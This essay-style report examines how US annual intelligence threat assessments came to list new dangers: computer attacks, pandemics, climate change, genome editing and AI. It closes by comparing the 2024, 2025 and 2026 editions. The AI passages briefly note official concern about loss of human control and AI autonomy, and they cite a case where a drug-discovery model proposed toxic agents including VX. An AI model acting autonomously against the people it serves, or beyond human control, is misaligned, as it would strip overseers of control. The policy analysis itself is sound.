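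Verton had a point, since Wilson had described a capability that half the world possessed and gave no sign that Cuba meant to use it. But Wilson was right when he told Wyden that Cuba had a "strong intelligence apparatus". At that time, the FBI was closing in on a suspected Cuban spy inside his own agency. The suspect, Ana Montes, was the agency's top political and military analyst on Cuba and had been spying for Havana for nearly 17 years, according to Stars and Stripes (2022). The FBI arrested her at the agency's headquarters that September.

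### The digital Pearl Harbor

In 1991 Winn Schwartau, a computer security analyst, warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack through computers that would shock the country as Japan's 1941 attack on the Pacific fleet had. Others soon used the phrase. In 1995 an employee of SAIC, a large government contractor, said that anyone with "a PC, a modem, a little skill and a lot of patience" could do a lot of damage, according to a collection of predictions at Elon University. In 1998 the computer scientist Peter Neumann said it might take "a Chernobyl-scale event" to get people's attention, and the record of a U.S. Senate hearing includes a plea not to wait for one. In 2012 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta spoke of physical destruction, loss of life and a paralyzed nation.

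The evidence for these warnings mostly showed that networks were vulnerable. Testers and teenagers had broken into military networks, but nobody had used a computer to black out an American city. George Smith made this objection in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998), calling the government's evidence "shaky at best". Lawson and Middleton later traced the Pearl Harbor phrase from 1991 to 2016 in *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2019). *Is 'Pearl Harbor' still a valid cyber metaphor?*, a C4ISRNET commentary on the research, reports that officials kept using the phrase despite criticism from academics and industry experts. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* describes advocates who deliberately appealed to fear because they were frustrated that nobody was listening and believed it would persuade people better than a rational discussion of strategy.

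The annual assessment was less alarming about cyberattacks than the politicians were. In February 2015 Clapper told senators that the country had to be prepared for a "cyber armageddon" but that he worried more about the constant barrage of smaller attacks it already faced, according to Nextgov's *DNI worries about cumulative, not catastrophic, cyber threat* (2015). Just Security read that year's assessment as an attempt to change the debate. In September, Clapper's *Worldwide Cyber Threats* (2015) repeated his 2013 judgment that a catastrophic attack was a remote prospect.

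He has been right so far. A 2015 computer attack cut off electricity in part of Ukraine for several hours, as Coats recalled in his 2017 assessment. In May 2021 criminals broke into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut down the main fuel line to the East Coast for several days. These attacks were serious, but much smaller than what Panetta had described. The danger may still arrive, because the Chinese hackers found in American infrastructure since 2023 were apparently preparing for a war. But people had been calling it imminent since Schwartau's testimony, and that was an exaggeration. The exaggeration may also have done some harm. Russia interfered in the 2016 election largely by stealing and publishing emails, and Lawson and Middleton report that many people now think the fixation on ruined power grids left the country poorly prepared for this.

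### Genome editing and the weapons list

On 9 February 2016 Clapper listed genome editing in the weapons of mass destruction section of his assessment, near North Korea's nuclear program and Syria's chemical weapons. Genome editing means cutting and pasting DNA inside living cells. Researchers already had ways of doing this, but CRISPR, which made it easy and precise, was less than four years old. Nobody was known to have harmed anyone with genome editing, which, according to ABC7 News (2016), the assessment had never listed before.

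Clapper wrote that research by countries with different regulatory or ethical standards from the West's "probably increases the risk" of harmful biological agents or products. His office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, used nearly the same wording on its web page *Biological Warfare*. The page gives two reasons for concern. The technology was cheap, widely available and developing fast, and in 2015 prominent biologists had questioned unregulated editing of the human germline, the cells that pass genes on to children. The biologists were worried about inherited changes in people, which seems out of place on a page about biological warfare. However, the page also states that researchers would probably still have trouble modifying genomes because the available tools were limited.

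Clapper could list the technology so early partly because the assessment already covered biological weapons, and he only had to add a new way of making them. The Pentagon, the FBI and the United Nations bioweapons office were also monitoring CRISPR by then, according to BioPharma Dive, which named gene drives as one of the main concerns. A gene drive is an altered gene that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, so it can spread through a wild population.

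The senators did not ask Clapper about any of this at the hearing. In May 2017, after genome editing had been on the weapons list for about a year, Coats moved it to a section on emerging technologies, between artificial intelligence and internet-connected household devices. He wrote there that governments and scientists would struggle to agree on ethics and regulation. The introduction to his weapons section mentions new discoveries in the life sciences but not genome editing. In January 2019, however, he again mentioned gene editing in connection with new biological weapons, in a paragraph about biotechnology in general.

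Clapper's listing of genome editing had no obvious effect. In 2017 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced $65 million for seven teams to work on controlling and reversing genome edits, but the Pentagon had been interested before the listing. The biologists' fear came true in November 2018, when a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison. No one is publicly known to have made a weapon with the technology, although a government that had done so would be unlikely to announce it.

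A technology can therefore enter the assessment within a few years of its invention, without a disaster happening first, if it fits an existing category. Adding a technology this way took little effort and committed nobody to act.

### Faked voices and the elections of 2024

In March 2024 the intelligence chiefs spent much of their annual hearing on AI and elections. Brett Holmgren, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, said that generative AI would "lower the barrier" for governments and groups with few resources to interfere in elections. Haines said Russia was using AI tools in its influence campaigns in Ukraine, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). In January, New Hampshire voters had received calls, arranged by an American political consultant, in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice told them not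 to vote in the primary.

Dozens of countries held national elections in 2024. Fakes circulated in many of them, but nobody has shown that AI decided a national result. Meta reported in December that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had identified around the major elections. Meta had an obvious interest in a low number, and its fact-checkers could count only what they caught. US intelligence agencies had similarly told reporters in September that AI was speeding up foreign influence campaigns but had not yet revolutionized them. One of the best-known Russian fakes that autumn used the old method of staging a video, which showed a man tearing up ballots in Pennsylvania.

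Holmgren correctly predicted that interference would get cheaper, and he did not predict that it would work. The more dramatic forecasts that fakes would overwhelm elections were wrong for 2024, but they may prove more accurate later because the tools have improved a great deal.

By March 2026 the subject had almost disappeared. Defense One found no meaningful mention of AI in election interference or disinformation in that year's assessment or at the hearing. That same week Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level". Republicans and the Trump administration had spent two years dismantling efforts against misinformation, including an office at the State Department, so the omission doesn't show that analysts had reassessed the danger and found it small.

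Even the quiet result of 2024 doesn't establish that the danger was small. Social media companies had removed foreign networks, and American agencies publicly exposed several Russian fakes within days. These efforts may have kept the danger in check.

### The year-2000 problem

People have had the same argument for a quarter of a century about the year-2000 problem, which Tenet's 1999 statement also listed. Programmers had saved memory by storing only the last two digits of each year, so a computer might treat 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest or delivery dates. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, by common estimates, and very little broke on 1 January 2000.

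The Y2K bug did cause some failures. A ground station that processed pictures from American spy satellites failed for several hours. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer got mothers' ages wrong, so more than 150 pregnant women received incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

An averted danger and an exaggerated one look the same afterwards because little happens in either case. Suppose one fault has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster, and repairs cut that to 1 percent. Suppose another only ever had a 1 percent chance, and the repairs were a waste of money. Either way, there is a 99 percent chance that no disaster happens. A quiet New Year's Day therefore gives no reason to favor one explanation over the other. Telling them apart requires knowing what would have happened without the repairs.

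Countries that did less to fix the Year 2000 bug offer the closest comparison to a world without the repairs. Skeptics point out that Italy and Russia started late, spent little and had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries depended less on computers and benefited from software already corrected elsewhere. Tests run before 2000 are more useful evidence. Engineers set clocks forward on test systems and watched programs fail, so the fault was certainly real. They could not test whether thousands of small failures would set each other off and bring down power grids and banks. Repairing the important systems was probably worth the money, but the predictions of general collapse were probably too pessimistic.

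The other warnings are harder to defend by arguing that precautions averted the disaster. The United States built no special defense against Cuban hackers that could explain their absence. It did have defenses against a digital Pearl Harbor, but foreign intruders got into critical infrastructure anyway and chose not to switch it off, most likely because they did not want a war.

### Does the assessment reward alarm?

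The columnist Michael Cohen argued in World Politics Review in February 2016 that the annual assessment was fear-mongering. According to Laipson's reply in the same magazine, *Making the Most of the Worldwide Threat Assessment*, he thought it often overstated threats and ignored opportunities for the United States to do good in the world. Cohen had been angrier in a Guardian column two years earlier, preserved by News Sniffer as *James Clapper might as well be called director of US fearmongering*. In it, he accused Clapper of deceiving Americans about the state of the world and bet that Clapper would say exactly the same thing the next year.

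Cohen could point to Clapper's testimony that he had never known a time with "more crises and threats around the globe", one of several such statements collected in the Cato Institute's *A Dangerous World*. In 2016 Clapper told senators that he could not recall "a more diverse array of challenges" in more than 55 years of intelligence work, a period that included the Cuban missile crisis. In his defense, he was counting dangers rather than measuring the largest, but most listeners would not have noticed the difference.

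Ellen Laipson, a former vice chair of the National Intelligence Council, answered that a threat assessment exists "to focus on the bad things that could happen", and that Congress needs it to set budget priorities. This answers Cohen's complaint that the assessment leaves out opportunities, which belong in some other document, but not the charge of exaggeration, since a report about threats can still describe a small threat as small. Her point about budgets also supports the critics, because if Congress uses the assessment to decide who gets money, the agencies that write it have a reason to make their subjects sound urgent, as Verton had said of Wilson.

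Intelligence chiefs also have an incentive to exaggerate because they can expect an official inquiry if they leave out a danger that later kills people, while Wilson's remark about Cuba earned him some mockery. Yet the written assessments contain less exaggeration than this would suggest. Wilson's prepared text was more cautious than his answer to Wyden, and Clapper's prepared texts were more cautious about computer attacks than Panetta's speech. The worst overstatement came in answers at hearings, opening remarks and the headlines that followed.

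A stock opening line can still be apt. At the February 2001 hearing, Tenet said, in words much like Clapper's, that "never in my experience" had American intelligence faced "such a dynamic set of concerns". In the same testimony, he put Osama bin Laden first, seven months before the attacks of September 11.

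## What decides when a danger gets onto the list?

In February 2001 George Tenet put Osama bin Laden first among the threats to the United States, and the attacks in September still surprised the government. Getting a danger onto the list and getting anyone to act on it are therefore separate problems. Scholars of intelligence have mostly studied the second, because they began with surprise attacks that someone had warned about. Political scientists have studied how problems reach a government's agenda, but usually problems such as oil spills or hurricanes. Neither group set out to explain a list of threats, so their ideas need some adapting to fit one.

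### Why warnings fail

The oldest explanation comes from Pearl Harbor. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, but the attack on the Pacific fleet still came as a surprise. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the evidence that points to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading information that arrives with it. "A mass and variety of signals" had preceded the attack, she wrote (quoted in the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*), but they were easy to pick out only once people knew which danger was real. In the book's foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed a "poverty of expectations", a habit of worrying about a few dangers because they are familiar rather than likely. On this view, a new danger reaches the list late because analysts don't expect it and so don't recognize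 the evidence, and collecting more evidence may only add noise.

The political scientist Richard Betts was more pessimistic. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that no reorganization could prevent intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous and the reforms that follow each failure don't last. He mostly blamed leaders, who "often hear but dismiss correct estimates". The usual remedies either take more time than leaders have or create new problems. For example, people will soon stop listening to an agency that always reports the worst case. If Betts is right, a danger can stay on the list for years without leading to any action, and an office created after a disaster will probably not last.

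Erik Dahl thinks the general warnings about a pandemic were bound to achieve little. Unlike Wohlstetter, he thinks Washington lacked the specific information it needed before Pearl Harbor. Precise warning also has to reach leaders who are willing to listen and act on it. In October 2019, before COVID-19, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and two partners ran an exercise about a new coronavirus sweeping the world, but even this vivid general warning helped no more than the written ones had. Dahl also believes that the top of the national security establishment can concentrate on only one problem at a time, and he writes that in January 2020 that problem was the president's impeachment.

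Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy looked instead at the people who give warnings. Clarke had some personal interest in the question, because he had warned about al-Qaeda before September 11 as White House counterterrorism adviser. Their 2017 book, *Warnings*, is about respected experts who predict a particular catastrophe. Garber (2017) calls these experts "contemporary prophets" in a review of the book, and Clarke and Eddy call them Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. According to Big Think, Clarke and Eddy consider the expert's qualities, the reaction of the people in power, the nature of the predicted event and the behavior of the critics. They applied this method to dangers that had not yet arrived, including a pandemic, rising seas, gene editing and artificial intelligence.

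In a talk reported by MIT News, Clarke described two common obstacles to heeding a warning. An official who hears a warning asks which other experts agree, and often few do. The official may also have what Clarke calls "first occurrence syndrome", a reluctance to believe in something that has never happened. This implies that a danger should get onto the list sooner if experts agree about it and if something similar has happened before.

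### Disasters that open a window

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book about how American policy gets made. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarizes his theory. Kingdon imagined three streams that mostly flow separately: problems, proposed policies, and politics, which includes the national mood and who holds office. When the streams join, a window opens briefly and advocates can get their proposal adopted. Officials may learn of a problem from statistics or from reports on existing programs, but Kingdon thought problems usually also "need a little push". The push can come from a disaster, a powerful symbol or "the personal experience of a policy maker".

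Birkland (2018) considers this definition too broad. In 1997 he had proposed a narrower one, which requires a potential focusing event to be sudden and fairly rare. The event must also harm a definable place or group, or reveal the possibility of greater harm to one, and the public and policymakers must learn of the event at practically the same time. Birkland's *After Disaster* examines earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and explains why some of them changed government agendas and others did not.

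The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also get enormous attention but seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues explain that when people already disagree strongly about a problem, each side uses the attention to promote its own account of it.

### Threats to one country and threats to everyone

Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, who developed the theory of securitization, argue that an issue becomes a security issue when an official persuades an audience that something valuable, usually the state, may not survive a threat without exceptional measures. The issue then moves out of ordinary politics. A border dispute or an epidemic can therefore be a security issue in one country and an administrative matter in another.

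Buzan and Wæver (2009) point out in *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* that states can easily present each other as threats, but someone who wants to protect all of humanity has more trouble finding an audience. They call an attempt to present something as a threat on a very large scale "macrosecuritization."

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, studied why such attempts fail. His dissertation covered the control of atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention and, from 2014, AI, according to the abstracts collected in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page. Sears found that the outcome depended on whether the great powers agreed. Agreement is possible when leaders think mainly about the survival of humanity, but if they think mainly about their own country, they fear a rival more than the shared danger. He expected that whether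 leaders put their own country first would depend on the stability of the balance of power, the strength of domestic groups with an interest in the matter, and the leaders' own beliefs.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears, adds a problem of timing. People disagreed about the danger of nuclear weapons when the weapons were new, and by the time most agreed, governments had come to depend on them. Rare catastrophes also get too little attention, because in any given period they probably won't happen. If a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, an assessment that looks one year ahead can reasonably call it unlikely every time, but the chance that it happens at least once in fifty years is about 40 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The public seems to reason similarly in surveys, where many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war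 might well kill them but did not name it among their country's biggest problems, according to the author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*.

### The three cases side by side

The first mentions in the table come from the directors' and other agency heads' testimony at the annual hearings, and earlier ones may exist.

| | Computer attacks | Pandemics | Climate change |
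|---|---|---|---|
| First serious warning | 1970 on shared computers; 1991 on attacks by terrorists | 1992 on new microbes | 1988 |
| First mention | January 1995 | By February 1996, as no threat to US security | By February 1996 |
| Own section | February 1996 | Passages by 2006; own chapter in 2022 | 2009; a heading on the environment in 1996 |
| Dedicated estimate | By June 1998 | 1987 on AIDS; January 2000 on all infectious disease | 2008, as a looser "assessment"; 2021, as a formal estimate |
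| Highest rank | First, in 2010 and from 2013 to 2019 | First among transnational issues, 2021 | In the opening pages, 2021 to 2024 |
| Removal | Faded after 2001, returned in 2008 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Foreign adversary | Yes | No | No |
| Harm to the government's own systems | Repeated break-ins | Little before 2020 | Storm and flood damage to bases |
| Agency in charge | FBI and Pentagon units from 1998; Cyber Command from 2010 | Divided; a small center had biosecurity in its name from 2022 | None; a CIA center from 2009 to 2012 |
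| Party dispute | Little | Strong from 2020 | Strong throughout |

The starting date for pandemics is when the US Institute of Medicine published a report warning that new infectious diseases would keep appearing and that the country was not ready for them. Doctors had been warning about influenza for much longer.

Computer attacks appeared in the testimony a year before they had their own heading. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Worldwide Intelligence Review* (1995) contains James Woolsey's last such statement as director. He listed "information warfare" among challenges that might take months or years to become a crisis, and said the country's growing dependence on information systems might create weaknesses that future enemies could exploit. A year earlier, the outline of transnational issues in his statement to the same committee had covered only weapons proliferation,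 terrorism, drugs and international economics.

Disease was first mentioned in February 1996, when Toby Gati, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, told senators at the annual hearing that Africa's wars, famines, "AIDs and other deadly diseases" did "not threaten our nation's security", though responding to them could tie up American troops (Gati, 1996). Deutch's prepared statement for the same hearing discussed germs only as weapons. The intelligence agencies had written their secret estimate on AIDS more than eight years earlier.

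The row for dedicated estimates can be used to calculate recognition lags. For computer attacks, the lag was at most seven years (1991 to 1998). For pandemics it was eight (1992 to 2000), and for climate change it was twenty (1988 to 2008), or thirty-three if only the formal estimate of 2021 counts. By these dates, the agencies recognized disease about as quickly as hacking, and climate change much more slowly. But if the count for computer attacks starts with the 1970 report, that lag becomes twenty-eight years and climate change no longer looks slow. Small differences between the three lags therefore mean little.

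### Analysts mostly saw these dangers

Wohlstetter's distinction between signals and noise explains little in this table. Climate scientists published their evidence, and intelligence analysts wrote about pandemics repeatedly. Banks and telephone companies hid the computer attacks against them, so analysts had too few signals rather than too much noise. Her distinction better explains why a particular attack or outbreak goes undetected, such as the Russian intrusions that nobody noticed for about two years.

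Schelling's phrase is more useful. Gati knew about AIDS but thought of it as one of Africa's tragedies, and British planners prepared for influenza because the earlier pandemics they remembered had been influenza. Both had the facts and put them in a familiar category. A familiar category can also help get a danger onto the list, as it did for genome editing, which fitted the existing section on weapons.

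Betts is right that some reforms wither. The CIA's climate center lasted three years, and in August 2025 Gabbard announced that she would fold the biosecurity center's work into other offices. Dahl wanted the government to bring back the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, a post it had abolished. But other reforms grew. Computer attacks went from a few sentences in 1995 to a military command in 2010, which is hard to explain if leaders simply dismiss correct warnings.

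Dahl's demand for specific warning doesn't quite fit that growth either. Mike McConnell won President Bush over in 2007 with a hypothetical attack on a bank, and Bush's receptiveness mattered more than the warning's precision. Dahl does write in Just Security that leaders must trust their intelligence advisers, and Bush seems to have trusted McConnell. Dahl's remark about one problem at a time fits better, because it explains why computer attacks faded when terrorism took over. But Dennis Blair put computer attacks first in 2010, weeks after a man had tried to blow up an airliner.

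The obstacles Clarke described predict the wrong result for all three dangers. Experts agreed about climate change more than about almost any other danger, yet it did worst. Influenza pandemics had happened in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so nobody could object that one had never occurred, yet the country ran short of masks. Computer attacks went to the top of the list even though none had ever crippled an American city. Clarke and Eddy also chose their past cases from among experts who turned out to be right, so those cases cannot show how many other experts had the same qualities and were wrong. Winn Schwartau, who warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991, was also a specialist with a specific prediction.

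In *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke proposes countering the neglect of unfamiliar warnings with a small group, drawn from every cabinet agency, that would look for such warnings and share what it finds. The group would do some of the work that *Global Trends* did until 2025.

### Does it take a disaster?

A danger can get onto the list without first causing a disaster in the United States. Woolsey mentioned information warfare before the exercise and break-ins that alarmed the Pentagon in 1997 and 1998. Blair added climate change in 2009 based on a projection to 2030. Disease is a less clear example, because AIDS was already killing large numbers of Americans when the agencies wrote their first estimate, but that estimate was about Africa.

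Disasters have more influence on rank. COVID-19 moved disease in one step from a passage deep inside the assessment to first place among the transnational issues. But it is an awkward example for Birkland's theory because, as DeLeo and colleagues point out, the pandemic was not sudden, unexpected by experts or confined to one place. They counted mentions of new diseases in *The New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* between 1995 and 2020, and compared the counts with the number of cases. The pandemic had a profound effect on mentions in both, but they found little sign in early 2021 that policymakers had learned lessons for the next one.

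In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how the public discovers a problem with alarm, then loses interest as it learns what a solution would cost. The health section, which lasted from 2021 to 2024, fits this pattern. According to DeLeo and colleagues, lawmakers often respond to a disaster by supporting an existing organization without asking whether it works. Congress did this in 2022, when it gave responsibility for foreign biological threats to a small office created to stop the spread of weapons.

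Computer attacks reached first place without a disaster. There were many smaller incidents, but most of the important ones fail Birkland's test because the public did not hear about them in time. The Pentagon kept the 2008 flash drive incident secret for almost two years, but the officials who wrote the assessment and designed Cyber Command had security clearances and knew about it. Kingdon's looser definition works better than Birkland's more careful one for dangers that governments discover in secret. It also includes policymakers' personal experience, such as McConnell's from running the NSA.

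Several small events may be more likely than one large event to get a danger onto the list. DeLeo and colleagues cite research on floods and other disasters in which single events rarely created an opportunity for policy change, but an accumulation of them did. Between June 1997 and the end of 1998, an exercise embarrassed the Pentagon, teenagers broke into its computers, and the Russian campaign was discovered. The Pentagon created its first task force for network defense in December 1998. Taiwan is an exception because SARS alone prompted its reforms, but SARS had killed people there and nobody in the United States.

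With climate change, even direct damage to the government had little effect. Hurricane Michael wrecked much of Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida in October 2018, and floods covered part of Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska five months later. Scientists can say that warming makes such damage more likely or more severe, but they cannot identify a culprit the way investigators did when they traced intrusions to Russia. People who already disagreed about climate change could therefore see the same damage and keep their opinions.

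### Does an enemy speed things up?

Computer attacks, the only one of the three dangers with a foreign enemy, got their own section fastest, five years after the 1991 warning. Climate change took twenty-one years. Pandemics took fourteen years to get a passage and thirty to get a chapter. Buzan and Wæver would expect this, and other cases support them. The agencies were created to watch threats like a hostile government's hackers, but to include climate change, analysts had to show how a drought might eventually help extremists.

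But a danger didn't need an enemy behind it to get onto the list, since the agencies wrote estimates on disease about as quickly as on computers. In 1996 Deutch gave the environment its own heading, next to the one on computers, and called environmental degradation a "growing threat". Unlike disease and computers, environmental degradation was among the seven threats President Clinton had just named in his State of the Union address, and Gati told the senators that these seven were "our highest priority". Kingdon's stream of politics explains the environment's inclusion better than securitization does, because the president had decided what mattered and the agencies followed.

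Securitization theory also sets a higher standard than a place on the list. Climate change appeared in fifteen editions without prompting exceptional measures. According to *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), every attempt so far to make nuclear weapons or climate change a security issue for all humanity has failed. *Emergency Measures* found that leading figures in the "war on terror" treated terrorism and climate change in radically different ways. Buzan and Wæver can explain that difference, but they have less to say about why American officials kept writing about climate change for so long when it had so little effect.

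The phrase "threat multiplier" probably explains how climate change got onto the list. It presented a danger to everyone as a danger to American interests, the kind of story Sears thought prevails inside governments. But he was writing about cooperation between great powers, whereas a national assessment needs only one government's consent. Presenting a shared danger as a national one can therefore get it onto one country's list while making it harder for countries to deal with it together. E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse* similarly argues that calling climate change a security threat left it to governments pursuing their own interests, and that the subject belongs back in ordinary public debate.

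Naming an enemy also changes what governments do. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* analyzed twenty-five statements about AI and found that talk of adversaries was used to justify extraordinary measures, while talk of risk accompanied prevention and ordinary regulation.

### Does an agency keep a danger listed?

An agency with a budget can't always keep its subject prominent in the annual assessment, though it can supply fresh material every year and would be expected to complain if the subject disappeared. *1999 Congressional Hearings* shows that by October 1999 Michael Vatis, who directed the FBI's new infrastructure protection center, was giving a Senate subcommittee his own cyber threat assessment. Yet computer attacks faded from the annual assessment a few years later, while the NSA and the Pentagon's network defenders were still at work. Climate change, by contrast, got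 more pages and moved closer to the front in 2013, the year after the CIA closed its climate center.

So a danger could drop off the list even when an agency was working on it, and could be listed without one. The more lasting benefit of an agency may be the people it trains. McConnell put computer attacks back on the list in 2008 because he had spent years at the NSA and then became Director of National Intelligence, which gave him access to the president. No one from the military's medical intelligence center has held that job. Dahl wants the center to be independent and report to the director, which would at least give its head a regular hearing.

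Disagreement between the parties matches the removals better than any other row. Republicans and Democrats argued about climate change throughout and about pandemics from 2020, and both subjects lost their sections. They never argued much about whether foreign hackers were dangerous. According to *PLAN E*, a Marine Corps University publication, the Biden administration had announced that it was putting the climate crisis "at the center" of foreign policy and national security. That made the subject an obvious target for the next administration. But Dan Coats kept climate change in three editions while the parties were arguing about it and the president called it a hoax, so a dispute makes a danger easier to remove, but the director still has to be willing to cut it.

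On this evidence, senior officials had the most influence over whether a danger was listed. Woolsey, Deutch, McConnell and Blair could each add a subject or move it up without waiting for a disaster, and this was easier when the subject fit an existing category. Association with an enemy also helped a danger move up the list. COVID-19 helped disease move up, though only for a few years. Dangers were most at risk of removal when the political parties disagreed about them.

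### How little three cases can prove

Each of these judgments could be wrong, because the possible causes in the table occur together. The table lists four: a foreign adversary, harm to the government's own systems, an agency in charge and a party dispute. Computer attacks involve an adversary, repeated harm, an agency in charge and little dispute. Pandemics and climate change involve no adversary, weak or divided agencies and a strong dispute. If each cause is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and the three cases cover only two or three of them. The cases therefore can't show whether computer attacks stayed on the list because of the adversary, the agency or the lack of dispute.

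The two removals also count as roughly one piece of evidence, because the same director's office left out both subjects in the same edition, perhaps for the same reason. All three dangers eventually got onto the list. Dangers that experts warned about and no director ever mentioned might show which obstacles are decisive, but the assessments contain no record of them.

Comparing other subjects helps separate some of the causes. Illegal drugs involve foreign enemies, a large agency and little party dispute about whether they are dangerous, yet in January 1994 they came third of Woolsey's four transnational issues, behind weapons proliferation and terrorism. An enemy and an agency therefore don't guarantee a high rank. Foreign interference in elections has both a named enemy and a party dispute, and in this case, at least, the enemy did not protect the subject from the dispute. Russia stole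 and published emails in 2016, and the director's office later got a center to track foreign influence. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that she would break up that center too, and the following March the assessment contained almost nothing about AI and elections.

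## What have threat assessments said about AI?

The US annual threat assessment first gave AI its own heading in February 2016, in the same edition that listed genome editing among the weapons of mass destruction. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, discussed AI in the opening pages, under cyber and technology. An earlier edition may mention AI in passing, but no earlier discussion is known. ChatGPT was released almost seven years later, so by the simplest measure the agencies were early.

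Clapper separated programs built for one task, such as recognizing speech, from "general AI" that would imitate much of human thought and was perhaps decades off. The Hill's *Intelligence chief warns of threats from AI* reported that he said wider use of AI could bring more exposure to cyberattack, trouble working out who was responsible for an attack, better foreign weapons and spying, and also accidents and unemployment, which can happen without an enemy. According to Mediaite's *New Intelligence Report*, he also warned that growing reliance on AI for "autonomous decision making" was creating new vulnerabilities. As an example, he cited false data and unexpected behavior by trading programs, which had already caused sharp swings in the stock market.

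### From accidents to adversaries

In May 2017, Dan Coats reused Clapper's list of five implications almost word for word but changed its subject. Clapper had described the implications of "broader AI deployment", while Coats, as quoted in SecurityWeek's *AI, IoT and Fake News Highlighted as On-going Cyber Threats*, described those of "our adversaries' abilities to use AI". The list doesn't quite fit the new subject, since it includes unemployment, and American unemployment would hardly follow from China's ability to use AI. The edit adapted a passage about a technology that might go wrong to a document about enemies.

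In 2018 Coats grouped AI with other disruptive technologies. He expected them to unsettle labor markets and advance faster than regulation, and he thought they would help adversaries build weapons that could "strike farther, faster, and harder", according to Digital Watch's *AI featured in the annual threat assessment of the US intelligence community*.

Coats's January 2019 edition came closer to describing a danger in AI itself. He expected people to trust AI systems with more and more decisions, and wrote that interactions between several advanced systems could produce unexpected results, including economic miscalculation and surprise on the battlefield. In a hypothetical case, two countries' air defense systems might respond to each other's moves within seconds, and each side's officers would learn what their own system had done only afterward. Coats also warned that adversaries would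 probably use deepfakes, which are convincing false images, audio or video made with machine learning, in their influence campaigns.

After the gap in 2020, the assessments mostly presented AI as a field in which China was catching up. The 2023 edition also raised a broader concern that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than governments and companies could prevent dangerous outcomes. Its foreword said that new technologies were "creating unprecedented vulnerabilities and attack surfaces" (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2023), which could refer to almost any digital technology.

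### 2024, 2025 and 2026 compared

The three most recent editions changed more from one to the next than the technology did. The last column of the table covers the statement that Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, prepared for the Senate hearing on the 2026 edition.

| | February 2024 | March 2025 | March 2026, written text | March 2026, Gabbard's statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
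| Heading | Shared, "Disruptive Technology" | None | Its own, "AI" | Short passage on technology |
| Fakes and influence operations | China, Russia and in general | China and Russia | Absent | Absent |
| Cyberattacks | "AI-generated computer viruses" | Chinese military plans | One clause, outside the cyber section | A likely accelerant, with an example |
| Chemical weapons | A possible consequence | Absent | Absent | Absent |
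| Use in war | Chinese research | Chinese and Russian uses | Already used in recent wars | Already used in recent wars |
| Harm without an enemy | "Unintended consequences" | Absent | Humans must keep control | Machines might act against Americans |

In its 2024 threat assessment, ODNI wrote that AI had reached its "industrial age", with large gains for some economies and unintended consequences ranging from deepfakes to new chemical weapons. It presumably meant consequences that AI developers did not intend, since people who make chemical weapons usually do so deliberately. Two bullets later, ODNI explained that AI speeds up the search for medicines by predicting how a compound will behave in the body. It didn't connect this with chemical weapons, although researchers at a small American drug company had publicly reported the connection in 2022. They had set their drug-discovery program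 to favor toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and in less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX.

The rest of the 2024 material concerned other governments. Chinese propagandists were experimenting with generative AI (models that produce text, images or sound), and the Chinese military was studying AI for guiding missiles and finding targets. Russia was working on deepfakes good enough to fool experts. At that year's hearing, CIA director William Burns said terrorist groups on the Arabian Peninsula had made AI videos to inspire lone attackers, according to Defense One.

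ODNI arranged the 2025 edition by perpetrator, which also left no room for climate change. The edition no longer listed AI among the transnational issues or discussed its unintended consequences. Its remaining material on AI was more concrete. ODNI wrote that China's military probably planned to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to create fake news, imitate people and "enable attack networks". Pro-China accounts had used AI-generated news anchors in 2024 to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion. The 2025 edition contains more evidence that AI strengthens known adversaries than the next edition does.

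In its March 2026 threat assessment, ODNI gave AI its own heading, alongside quantum computing, in a chapter called "Technological Challenges". The section is about a page long and mainly discusses which country leads in AI. ODNI wrote that the United States has a "first-mover advantage", that China aims to displace it by 2030, and that both countries prioritize advanced chips. The section mentions control twice. The first mention follows a sentence about growing global interest in generative AI: "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". A page later, at the end of a paragraph on military and intelligence uses, ODNI wrote that these uses carry risks and require careful engineering to "mitigate risk of AI autonomy before they are broadly deployed".

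That paragraph is somewhat inconsistent, because ODNI reported that armed forces had already used AI to influence targeting in recent conflicts, then asked for the risk to be dealt with before broad deployment. ODNI also did not consider whether a race with China might leave less time for careful engineering, although it recommended both speed and caution in the same section.

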